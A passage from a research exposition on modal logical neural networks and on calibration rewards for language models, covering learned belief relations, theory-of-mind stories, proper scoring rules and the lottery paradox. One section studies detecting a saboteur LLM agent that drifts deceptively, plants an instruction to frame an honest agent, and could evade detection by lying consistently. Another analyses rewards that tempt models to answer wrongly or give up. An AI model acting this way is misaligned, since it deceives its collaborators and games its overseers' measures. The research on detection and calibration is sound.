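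A[w, v] is still 0.9 only because the report provided no test of it. A high entry in a learned relation can mean either that the evidence supports it or that there was no evidence. Bd(w) is 1 minus the degree to which the robot leaves open a world with a closed door, which is different from a credence. A robot with no opinion leaves both worlds fully open, so its beliefs that the door is open and that it is closed both have the value 0, whereas its credences would add up to 1. A Bd(w) of 0.9 therefore doesn't imply anything about how often the robot is right.

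### An agent that considers nothing possible

If A[w, v] were also 0, the robot would leave no world open. Every belief, including both Bd and B¬d, would have the value 1, just as an agent in a Kripke model believes everything at a world with no accessible worlds. Every report of the form "I believe p" would then add nothing to the training loss, so a program trained only on such reports can reach a perfect score by learning an empty relation.

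One remedy is to assert axiom D as "at least one world is accessible", which adds a penalty of 1 minus the largest entry in the agent's row of the matrix. Another is to add reports of ignorance. "I do not know whether the door is open" means that the robot considers both d and ¬d possible. The value of "the robot considers p possible" is the maximum over all worlds v of max(0, A[w, v] + p(v) − 1), so this report requires one accessible world with an open door and another with a closed one. Reports of ignorance have the opposite weakness if used alone, since a robot that considers every world possible satisfies them all.

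D is the weaker remedy because any accessible world satisfies it, including the wrong one. Sulc found this in a model of traffic rules, where the relation links a car's situation to its permitted next moves and D means that some move is always permitted. A written rule forbade entering a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. When Sulc added D only as a term in the loss, the forbidden move became permitted again during training in three of five runs, because nearly all the gradient for D went to whichever move was already most permitted. Sulc solved the problem by building the rule into the relation so that training could not change it. The model then usually permitted waiting at the crosswalk, which no driver in the training data had done in that situation.

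### Robots in a warehouse

The tutorial's first experiment has four robots, eight shelves and four boxes, and every robot knows the number of boxes. Each of the 70 ways to place the boxes is a world. Robot 1 sees shelves 1 to 4, robot 2 sees 3 to 5, robot 3 sees 5 to 8, and robot 4 sees 2 and 7. The program receives only the robots' reports about each shelf ("I know it is occupied", "I know it is empty" or "I do not know"), not which shelves each robot sees.

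Sulc gave the program the reports from 28 worlds and compared two forms of relation. In the first, the program learns a separate number for every pair of worlds. In the second, it learns one weight per shelf for each robot. A large weight means the robot can tell apart two worlds that differ on that shelf.

The version with shelf weights found exactly which shelves each robot sees in all five runs, and correctly predicted every report from the other 42 worlds. The version with separate numbers failed on those worlds because no report constrained their rows. The entries kept their starting value of 0.02, so the missing data produced the empty relation again, and the robots appeared to know everything.

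Other methods predicted the reports about as well. Logistic regression, a statistical classifier, got 99% of the held-out reports right. Sulc's hand-built Kripke model, which counted a shelf as visible to a robot if the robot always reported knowing its state, got all of them right. The learned relation is more useful for questions the reports did not cover. Suppose robot 2 sees that shelves 3 to 5 are empty. The four boxes must be on the other five shelves, so robot 2 knows that at least one of shelves 1 and 2 is occupied, but not which. A classifier of single shelves needs a rule for combining its answers. One such rule is that a robot knows "a or b is occupied" only if it knows that a is occupied or knows that b is, and this rule gives the wrong answer here. The relation with shelf weights gave correct answers to all such questions, and to questions about what one robot knows about another's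 knowledge.

### A stuck camera

Sulc then made robot 3's camera always show shelf 7 as occupied. In the 35 worlds where shelf 7 is empty, the robot reports that it knows the shelf is occupied. In four of these worlds, shelves 5, 6 and 8 are occupied, so the robot thinks it has located all four boxes and also reports that it knows shelves 1 to 4 are empty, although one of them holds the fourth box. That makes 39 false reports out of 560.

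To see what kind of attitude a learned relation represents, Sulc scores it against the axioms. The scores are averages over worlds of how well the relation meets each axiom's condition:

- T: the average of A[u, u].
- 4: the average value of "if A[u, v] and A[v, w], then A[u, w]".
- 5: the average value of "if A[u, v] and A[u, w], then A[v, w]".

The original door model would score 0.5 on axiom T, because v is accessible from itself and w is not. Weak relations can score well on axioms 4 and 5 trivially. In Łukasiewicz's logic, "p and q" has the value max(0, p + q − 1), so two links of 0.5 together have the value 0, and any implication from them is fully true. The tutorial therefore scores axioms 4 and 5 only on triples of worlds that test them, and compares the result with the score for a shuffled copy of the matrix.

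For this test, Sulc used reports from all 70 worlds and imposed no axiom. The three robots with working cameras scored 0.96 to 0.98 on T. Robot 3 scored 0.48, close to the 0.50 of its true relation, and failed only T. The program thus distinguished robot 3's beliefs from the other robots' knowledge without labels showing which reports were false. However, it could detect the stuck camera as a failure of T only because it had the true placement of the boxes in each world to compare with what the robot left open.

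Since knowledge requires truth, a designer might want to impose T from the start. The result depends on how the designer does this:

| Imposed on robot 3 | Score on T | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.48 | The score on T |
| T exactly, with every A[u, u] set to 1 | 1 by construction | 39 reports that no relation can satisfy |
| S5 as a set of penalties | 0.98 | A slightly worse fit to the robot's reports (0.91 instead of 0.96) |
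| 4 and 5 as penalties | 0.49 | The score on T |

When T is enforced exactly, the learned relation cannot fit the false reports, so they stand out, and they match the robot's actual errors shelf by shelf. With soft penalties, training raises A[u, u] nearly everywhere and fits the false reports poorly, as they make up only 7% of the total. The relation then looks like that of a robot with a working camera, and a fit of 0.91 could easily be attributed to noise.

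Sulc concludes that an imposed axiom can no longer be checked. Similarly, if a developer trains a language model to satisfy D, the model's later success on a test of D is no longer independent evidence about its beliefs. Sulc advises designers to impose only axioms they know to hold. Following this advice can reduce accuracy, because imposed axioms make up for missing data. When Sulc gave the version with separate numbers the reports from only 10% of worlds, the S5 penalties raised its accuracy on the remaining worlds from 0.21 to 0.91.

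### From first-order beliefs to fourth-order ones

In the warehouse example, the facts at each world were listed in a table, but in the tutorial's theory-of-mind experiment, a network has to extract the relation from a story. Suppose Anne and Bob are in a kitchen with a ball in a box. Bob leaves, and Anne moves the ball to a basket. The story contains two events involving the ball, and a world is a set of events that may have happened. Bob saw only the first event, so the only world he considers possible is the one where the ball is still in the box.

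The network reads the story once for each person, with "you" in place of that person's name, and estimates the probability that the person saw each event. The degree to which Bob leaves a world open is the smallest of these probabilities, with 1 minus the probability used for each event that the world leaves out. Suppose the network gives 0.9 that Bob saw the ball in the box and 0.2 that he saw Anne move it. Then:

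- the world with only the first event gets min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8;
- the world with both events gets min(0.9, 0.2) = 0.2;
- the worlds with only the second event and with neither get 0.1 each.

Among the worlds where the ball is not in the box, the one with both events is the most open to Bob, at 0.2. The sentence "Bob believes that the ball is in the box" therefore has the value 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the training data mark this sentence as true, the gradient update lowers the probability that Bob saw the move, without any labels for who saw what.

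Sulc trained the network on 3,000 generated stories, using only questions about what one person believes. To answer a nested question such as "Where does Anne think Bob thinks the ball is?", the program applies Bob's relation within the worlds that Anne considers possible. It can repeat this step to any depth, although training included no nested questions.

The table shows the share of correct answers, including on Hi-ToM, the benchmark that Lei and colleagues used for RecToM. None of the questions are about stories in which characters lie.

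| Stories | Method | First order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | MLNN | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hi-ToM | Exact rule, given who saw what | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Generated | MLNN | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Generated | Same network, trained on the exact rule | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the exact rule, the answer is the object's location after the last event that everyone in the chain saw. On Hi-ToM, most of the MLNN's decline would remain even with perfect information about who saw what. On the generated stories, the decline comes mainly from the smooth operator, since the same network made no errors after training on the rule that the operator approximates.

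Nesting the operators clearly helped. When the same network answered questions directly, its accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.38 as the nesting increased. The accuracy of the language model gpt-oss 120B, which received the rule in its prompt, fell from 0.95 to 0.66. But simpler methods match the MLNN. The stories follow fixed templates, so an ordinary parser could extract who was in the room, and the exact rule would then determine the answer. RecToM did better than the MLNN, though on a different selection of Hi-ToM questions.

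Training was also fragile in ways that are relevant to contradiction losses generally. In a pilot, a version that multiplied the probabilities instead of taking the smallest made every entry tiny, and the network learned that nobody saw anything. The network could also satisfy every target of the form "not in the drawer" by having a person believe that the object was nowhere, so Sulc added the axiom that each person believes it is somewhere. With the interval cost, 1 − U, the network learned in all five runs that everyone saw everything, even though the true answer had a lower cost. Sulc replaced the interval cost with an ordinary classification loss on the midpoint of the interval.

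### The negotiator whose stance drifts

After training, the same costs can help locate a contradiction. Sulc changed one character's report to a wrong location in each of 200 stories, and the altered character had the highest cost in 97% of them. Picking a character at random would have found the altered one in 20%.

Sulc and Naddour's revised work applies the idea to language models. Six agents running on the same model negotiate a budget of $50,000 over twelve rounds, and one of them is a saboteur whose position on the budget is incoherent. In the simplest scenario, the saboteur openly switches sides. In the subtle one, its position drifts in polite, hedged language, while a loud but honest agent serves as a decoy. In the third, the saboteur also plants an instruction in its messages that frames an honest agent.

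A separate language-inference model, which estimates whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares every message with the claim "the budget is fair". If an agent's messages keep conflicting, its lower bound ends up above its upper bound, which gives it a low coherence score. The program then learns a matrix of how much each agent should trust every other agent, and identifies the least trusted one as the saboteur. For comparison, the model that ran the agents also read the whole transcript and picked a suspect itself. Five models with three runs each gave 15 cases per scenario.

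| Scenario | Found by the MLNN pipeline | Found by the model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Open switching | 15 | 15 |
| Polite drift with a decoy | 12 | 3 |
| Drift with a planted instruction | 15 | 5 |

Sulc and Naddour credit the difference to the language-inference model at the front of the pipeline. This model compares each message with a fixed claim, so the decoy's tone has no effect. When they replaced it with a language model that scored content, the pipeline found all 15 saboteurs in the subtle scenario. They also prove why the modal layer makes no difference to detection. Let cⱼ be the coherence score of agent j, and let A[i, j] be agent i's trust in j. "Everyone whom agent i trusts is coherent" is fully true for every i exactly when A[i, j] ≤ cⱼ for every pair. A plain penalty that adds up every excess of trust over coherence reaches zero under the same condition.

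The advantage over the judge is also limited to small models. In the subtle scenario, the judge's three successes all came from the largest model (14 billion parameters), which did as well as the pipeline. The method detects incoherence, not dishonesty, so a saboteur that repeated the same false claim in every round would have a perfect coherence score, while an honest agent that changed its mind might not. Whether a reformed agent regains trust depends on how many rounds the score covers. Its early contradictions continue to count if the score covers all twelve rounds, but eventually drop out if it covers only the last four.

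The matrix also illustrates the lesson of the stuck camera. Sulc and Naddour fixed each agent's trust in itself at 1, so the relation scores exactly 1.00 on T. As they point out, this score results from their assumption and is not evidence about the agents.

A drone experiment in the tutorial checks each drone's messages against what the other drones can see. One of the five drones is an attacker that broadcasts a false position and reports an obstacle as clear, and another is honest but inaccurate. If drone b reports a position that drone a can see is empty, a's belief based on b's message contradicts what a knows. Distrusting every drone would remove all such contradictions, so Sulc adds a penalty for distrust. Average trust in the attacker fell to 0.01, while median trust in the inaccurate drone was 0.53. The team completed a relay in 99% of rounds, compared with 2% when it believed every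 message and 86% when it used the three drones with the fewest failed checks. The method assumes a single attacker, since several attackers that agreed with one another could outvote the healthy drones.

For every task in the tutorial, Sulc reports a simpler method that does as well as the MLNN, or nearly as well, and for code review simpler methods do better. The MLNN was right about whether to accept a change 86.7% of the time. Accepting every change that passed the automatic tests was right 93.6% of the time. Logistic regression on all the reviews was right 98.5% of the time, though it needed every reviewer's report. The case for a learned relation is therefore that it can be used to answer further questions and that people can inspect it.

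### Possibilities as paths

An MLNN needs a list of all possible worlds. With a million worlds, a full matrix would have a trillion entries. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so its possible states cannot be listed.

*Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the matrix with a learned random process. The process generates many possible paths from a starting state, and the accessible worlds are the states along them. An agent believes that it will stay safe to the extent that even the worst paths are safe. It considers a collision possible to the extent that the path closest to a collision leads to one. Without randomness there would be only one path, so the agent would believe whatever it considered possible and could never be undecided.

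Knowledge and belief differ in where the paths start. For knowledge, they start from the true state, which makes axiom T more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it. For belief, they start from the state the agent takes itself to be in, so T can fail. Axiom D holds automatically because there is always at least one path, which rules out the empty relation. Axiom 4 holds approximately because continuing along a path gives another path of the same process.

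In the paper's example, five rovers cross an area with a chasm, and one rover's internal model puts the chasm in the wrong place. The program looks for cases where this rover believes it will always be safe while the group, using working sensors, knows that a collision is possible. The belief rose above its threshold of 0.8 within the first few rounds of training and then stabilised, and the possibility also passed its threshold of 0.3. This experiment demonstrates less than the one with the stuck camera, in which the program inferred from the reports that one robot's relation failed T. The designer of the rover example made T fail by starting the rover's paths from a mistaken state, so the program had no fault of that kind left to discover.

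The guarantees are weaker too. In an MLNN, the smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so it is a conservative estimate. The continuous version averages over paths instead of summing over them, so its result can be too high. Suppose that one path in 100 ends in the chasm, with a safety value of 0, and the other 99 have the value 1. The worst case is 0, so by the ordinary rule the rover does not believe that it will be safe. At a temperature of 0.1, the continuous formula gives −0.1 × ln(0.01 + 0.99e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.46. *Continuous Modal Logical Neural Networks* states that its lower bound can exceed the classical truth value, and proves its bounds only for a semantics that weights bad outcomes by their likelihood.

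## Whether penalising confident error produces calibration

A contradiction loss can teach a program which drone or negotiator to distrust. In the first version of the tutorial, from February 2026, Sulc made the stronger claim that calibration emerges when the loss penalises hallucinations, defined as Bp ∧ ¬p, a belief in something false. If so, developers could use the same tools that remove contradictions to make a model's confidence match its accuracy.

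The formula Bp ∧ ¬p is the negation of axiom T (Bp → p), so penalising it amounts to training for an axiom that KD45 leaves out. If a belief in p has the value b, the penalty is b when p is false and 0 when p is true.

### Five agents and a ceiling of two thirds

Sulc's experiment used five simulated agents whose answers came with a confidence c between 0 and 1. The program learned a factor θ for each agent, limited to at most 2, and used it to turn confidence into belief:

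> Bp = cθ / (1 + cθ)

One main term of the loss penalised belief in wrong answers, and the other favoured higher belief. A regulariser held belief down, with a weight of 0.1 compared with 1.0 for the main terms. Training produced factors of 2.00, 2.00, 1.26, 2.00 and 1.02. The method reached an F1 score of 0.894 in detecting hallucinations, compared with 0.667 for the baseline.

However, the formulas rule out calibration. Sulc does not make the following calculations, but they use only the belief formula and the loss weights.

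Belief is highest when the stated confidence c is 1 and the factor θ is 2, which gives 2/3. An agent that is right 90% of the time should get a belief of 0.9, but it can't get more than 0.67. If it states a confidence of 0.9, its belief is at most 1.8/2.8, or about 0.64. A belief of 0.9 at that confidence would require θ to be 10.

The loss also fails to restrain belief in wrong answers. If belief in a wrong answer rises by 0.1, the penalty for false belief rises by 0.1 and the other main term falls by 0.1, so only the regulariser is left to keep that belief low. This fits the learned factors, since none is below 1 and three are at the maximum.

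The factors may still rank the agents correctly. If wrong answers have no net effect, the factor presumably depends on how often right answers raise it, so more reliable agents should get higher factors. A good ranking is enough to detect many hallucinations, but calibration requires the factors themselves to be right.

Sulc called the method unsupervised, but the loss and the detection score both use the true answer. A detector that has the true answer can find every wrong answer by checking it against the true one, without estimating belief. The current version of the tutorial no longer contains the experiment and illustrates belief with the theory-of-mind stories instead.

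### Why a linear penalty rewards overstatement

A formula that let belief reach 1 would remove the ceiling, but the penalty itself would still be a problem. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a door is open, and a robot has to state a credence q that it is. The table shows the average penalty for several values of q under three scoring rules. Under the first, the penalty is q if the door is closed and 0 if it is open. Under the second, a linear rule, it is the distance between q and the outcome, where open is 1 and closed is 0. Under the third, the Brier score, it is the square of that distance.

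| Stated credence | False belief only | Linear penalty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A robot penalised only for false beliefs does best by believing nothing. Under the linear penalty, it does best by claiming certainty. If the door is open in 70% of cases, stating a probability of 0.7 that it is open gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 1 gives only 0.30, because the robot is penalised only in the 30% of cases where the door is closed. Of these three rules, only the Brier score gives 0.7 the lowest expected penalty.

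The same holds for other probabilities. If p is the chance that the door is open, the average linear penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 1 if p is above 0.5 and at q = 0 if p is below 0.5. Training on this penalty therefore pushes an agent towards certainty whenever the evidence favours one side.

A scoring rule is a penalty that depends on the stated credence and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability minimises the expected penalty. For the Brier score, the proof takes two lines:

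> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²
>
> = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on q, so the robot cannot reduce it by changing its answer. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the robot does best only by answering honestly, with q equal to p.

The proof also shows how the Brier score relates to calibration. Suppose a robot states a probability of 0.8 that a door is open, and does so at 100 doors. If p now stands for the share of those doors that are open, the same algebra gives the robot's average score, and the term (q − p)² is its squared calibration error at that level of confidence. That term is zero if 80 doors are open and 0.0625 if 55 are.

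The remaining term, p(1 − p), is smaller when the robot can tell the doors apart. If 80 of the 100 doors are open and the robot always answers 0.8, its average score is 0.16. Suppose it can pick out 50 doors that are all open, and 30 of the other 50 are open. If it answers 1 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, it is still calibrated, but its average score falls to 0.12. A proper score thus rewards informative answers as well as calibrated ones.

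The logarithmic score is also proper. The penalty is −ln q if the door is open and −ln(1 − q) if it is closed. In the example, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of about 0.61, while stating 1 gives an infinite average penalty, because the penalty is infinite whenever the door is closed.

### What a penalty on false beliefs does produce

A yes-or-no belief has no degree to overstate, so the penalty works differently. Suppose an agent gains R points for believing a truth, loses W points for believing a falsehood, and gets nothing if it has no belief either way. If p has probability P(p), believing it gains R × P(p) − W × (1 − P(p)) points on average. This is positive exactly when

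> P(p) > W / (R + W).

An agent that maximises its expected score therefore believes whatever is more probable than this threshold. Kenny Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2016) and Kevin Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019) use this reasoning to support the Lockean thesis that rational belief is credence above a threshold. If a false belief loses four times as many points as a true one gains, the threshold is 0.8. If it loses 19 times as many, the threshold is 0.95. If a true belief gains no points, the threshold is 1, and believing something never raises the agent's score.

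The stakes also determine whether axiom D holds. If W is at least as large as R, the threshold is at least 0.5. A sentence and its negation cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so an agent with coherent credences will not believe both. But if the reward for a true belief is twice the penalty for a false one, the threshold falls to 1/3. An agent that considers an open and a closed door equally likely would then believe both "the door is open" and "the door is closed".

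A penalty on false beliefs can make an agent cautious to a chosen degree, which is useful. But the agent's list of beliefs is the same whether its credence in one of them is 0.96 or 0.999.

### A lottery with 100 tickets

A threshold also conflicts with axiom K, as the example of the 100 doors showed. The lottery paradox, which the American philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced in 1961, makes the conflict worse. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and exactly one will win. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, because the probability of this is 0.99. By K and necessitation, it should then believe that all 100 tickets will lose. But it is certain that one will win, so it believes a contradiction.

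The combined belief about the lottery is certainly false, not just improbable like the one about the doors, even though the agent's credences are coherent and each separate belief passed the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.995 would remove the problem for this lottery but not for one with 1,000 tickets, and any threshold below 1 fails for a large enough lottery.

The inconsistent agent even scores higher. For a threshold of 0.95, R is 1 and W is 19. An agent that believes of each ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one, so it scores 99 − 19 = 80 points whichever ticket wins. An agent with no beliefs about individual tickets scores 0. A developer who combined this penalty with a contradiction loss for "if every ticket loses, no ticket wins" would train the model in opposite directions.

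Kyburg's response was to give up closure: believing each of several sentences does not commit an agent to believing all of them together. Leitgeb's stability theory, which Dies and colleagues adapted to language models, keeps closure and lets the threshold vary instead. The agent's beliefs are whatever is true throughout some set of worlds X, as in a Kripke model, so K and D hold automatically. In the simplest version of the theory, X is stable if it stays more likely than not whatever the agent learns, as long as the new information is compatible with X. With a finite number of worlds, each with some probability, a set that leaves some of them out is stable exactly when

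> every world in X is more probable than all the worlds outside X together.

The hardest test for X is learning that the actual world is either the least probable world in X or one of the worlds outside X. If X is still more likely than not, it passes every other test too.

Suppose a robot gives a probability of 0.6 to the door being open, 0.25 to its being ajar and 0.15 to its being closed. "Open" is stable by itself because 0.6 is more than the other two combined, so the robot can believe that the door is open. In the lottery, each of the 100 tickets has a probability of 0.01 of winning. Any set that leaves out even one possibility is unstable, because the possibilities outside it are together at least as probable as any single one inside it. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose.

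Leitgeb's theory also explains why it can seem reasonable to believe that one's own ticket will lose. If the agent distinguishes only between "ticket 1 wins" and "another ticket wins", the second possibility has a probability of 0.99 and is stable by itself. So what the agent believes depends on which possibilities it distinguishes.

This dependence is also the theory's main weakness. Suppose the robot divides "open" into ten equally probable positions of the door, with a probability of 0.06 each. Each position is less probable than "closed", so "open" is no longer stable, and the only stable set is now the one containing every possibility. The robot has learned nothing about the door, yet it can no longer believe that the door is open. This makes the theory awkward to apply to a language model, because users can always ask the model about finer details.

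### From many thresholds to one credence

We learn more by varying the stakes than by using a single threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a quiz that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns 0. With these stakes, the formula for the threshold gives exactly t, so a model should answer when its credence is above t. A model with a credence of 0.85 would answer if t were 0.5 or 0.8 and decline if t were 0.9.

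Instead of setting many quizzes, a developer can ask the model for a confidence c. The model then gets the points it would have earned by answering every quiz with a threshold below c and declining the rest. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the results in this way, with any positive weight on each threshold, gives a proper score. With the weight 2(1 − t), the sums for right and wrong answers are

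> right: 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²
>
> wrong: −c²

This score is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score. Penalising false beliefs can therefore produce calibration, provided the penalty covers the whole range of stakes and true beliefs receive the matching reward.

### Paying for a right answer and an honest confidence

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-reasoned answer, and stated confidence has no effect. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an assessment of its uncertainty and a confidence q. RLCR subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward.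 At a confidence of 0.7, the reward is 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one.

One might worry that a model would answer wrongly on purpose and state a confidence of 0, which gives a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that this does not pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

> p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

For any given answer, the model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

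This result depends on the balance between the two parts of the reward. With the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 receives no penalty, which is the best possible result. If the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns 2p² − p on average. This is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model gains by giving up on difficult questions. Tan and colleagues tested these cases with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on questions about supplied texts, after removing some of the sources. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

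| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Minus Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model trained on the Brier score alone gave almost no right answers. With the doubled penalty, the loss of accuracy was proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some models trained with such rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the penalty barely changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

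In Damani and colleagues' experiments, adding the Brier score greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. All the results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
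|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tested on text questions) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Text questions, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Text questions, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (tested on maths) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to think about uncertainty did. Damani and colleagues took the model they had trained on text questions for correctness alone and told it to analyse its uncertainty, which lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

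A model can have a calibration error as low as 0.03 even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated a confidence of 0.62 would have no calibration error, and its Brier score would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score on the text questions was 0.21, only a little better. Its confidence did carry some information, though. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, weighting each vote by the stated confidence produced more right answers than a simple majority vote.

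The training also made the model's beliefs more consistent, although the reward contained no contradiction loss. If only one answer can be right, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives should add up to at most 1. On the text questions, the sums for RLCR were close to 1. On unfamiliar tasks they often exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained only for correctness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore describes the reward as an incentive for calibration rather than a guarantee of it.

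### Does calibration cost accuracy?

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the method on three models and found larger drawbacks. They trained the models on maths problems and tested them on six maths benchmarks, including difficult competition problems, and six non-maths benchmarks. Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence level, for its reasoning. It penalises any gap between the two confidence levels if the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong.

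| Model | Reward | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3 8B | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
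| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

RLCR improved calibration for every model, but it lowered the Llama model's accuracy by more than seven percentage points. RL-ARC recovered much of that accuracy and reduced the calibration error further. However, its formula is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and the two extra penalties have equal weight. The stated confidence with the highest expected reward is then about 0.58 if that weight is 1, and about 0.69 if it is 0.1. The reward therefore favours understating confidence, and part of the improvement may come from offsetting the models' tendency to overstate it.

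Proper rewards can also differ in this way while a model is still learning. The best confidence to state is the same under all of them, but the penalty for missing it varies. Under the Brier score, a model with a 70% chance of success loses 0.04 on average, compared with stating 0.7, whether it states 0.9 or 0.5. Giving every threshold in the quiz the same weight produces another proper reward, under which the model loses about 0.13 for stating 0.9 and 0.05 for stating 0.5. Tan and colleagues found that models trained with rewards that penalise overstatement more tended to be less overconfident.

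In theory, RLCR should not reduce accuracy, since giving the best answer maximises the reward. In practice it does, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Their proof assumes that a model's more confident responses are right more often. Under this assumption, training that makes right responses more common also raises the model's average confidence, but an overconfident model needs its confidence to fall. Improving accuracy and improving calibration therefore conflict during training, even though a fully trained model could achieve both.

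Ma and colleagues address this by rewarding the two parts of a response separately. Correctness affects only the reward for the reasoning and the answer, while calibration affects only the reward for the words that state the confidence. This removes the incentive to answer wrongly in order to appear calibrated. On five maths benchmarks, a Qwen3 8B model trained this way was as accurate as one trained only for correctness, and its calibration error fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128.

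Ma and colleagues base their calibration reward on the absolute distance between confidence and outcome, and Tan and colleagues object that this is not a proper scoring rule. The objection matters less than it would for a single outcome, because Ma and colleagues partly replace the outcome with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. With one attempt and a 70% chance of success, a confidence of 1 earns the highest expected reward, as in the table for the door. With eight attempts, the best confidence is 0.75, the median share of right answers.

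### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

All these rewards need someone to supply the right answers during training, and the calibration they produce does not always carry over to other subjects. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR on maths problems. The trained model was well calibrated on other maths problems, but its calibration error was 0.730 on factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. This was only a small improvement on the original model, which had an error of 0.873 and answered only about 10% of those questions correctly.

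Zhang and colleagues then continued training on the factual questions without using the correct answers. Their method samples several responses to each question, treats the most common answer as correct, and uses the Brier score to move the confidence in each answer towards the share of responses that gave it. If six of eight responses name the same city, the target for that city is 0.75. This further training reduced the calibration error to 0.290.

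The method uses agreement among a model's responses in place of correctness, so it works only as well as agreement predicts correctness. Zhang and colleagues prove that their training objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between an answer's share of the responses and its actual chance of being right. If a model makes the same mistake in all eight responses, the target is 1 and the method trains it to be certain of a wrong answer. Training can also create such cases, because rewarding the most common answer makes that answer more common, which raises the target again. Zhang and colleagues slow this feedback by taking the targets from a running average of earlier responses.

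## What consistency leaves open and what evidence adds

A model that gives the same wrong answer in eight attempts out of eight is perfectly consistent. Credences can also obey every law of probability and still be inaccurate. In a comment on Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Joseph Kadane describes someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on even-numbered ones. This person is coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them, but a few days of ordinary weather would show that they are badly calibrated.

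### Calibrated but incoherent

Calibrated credences can also be incoherent. Suppose a robot gives one credence that a door is open and another that it is closed, for each of 20 doors. For ten doors it gives 0.8 to "open" and 0.4 to "closed", and eight of these doors are open. For the other ten it gives 0.4 to both. The credences are calibrated because 8 of the 10 claims given 0.8 are true, and so are 12 of the 30 given 0.4 (two about the first ten doors and one about each of the others). They are incoherent because the two credences for each door add up to 1.2 or 0.8 instead of 1.

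| Credence | Statements | True |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | "Open", first ten doors | 8 of 10 |
| 0.4 | "Closed", first ten doors | 2 of 10 |
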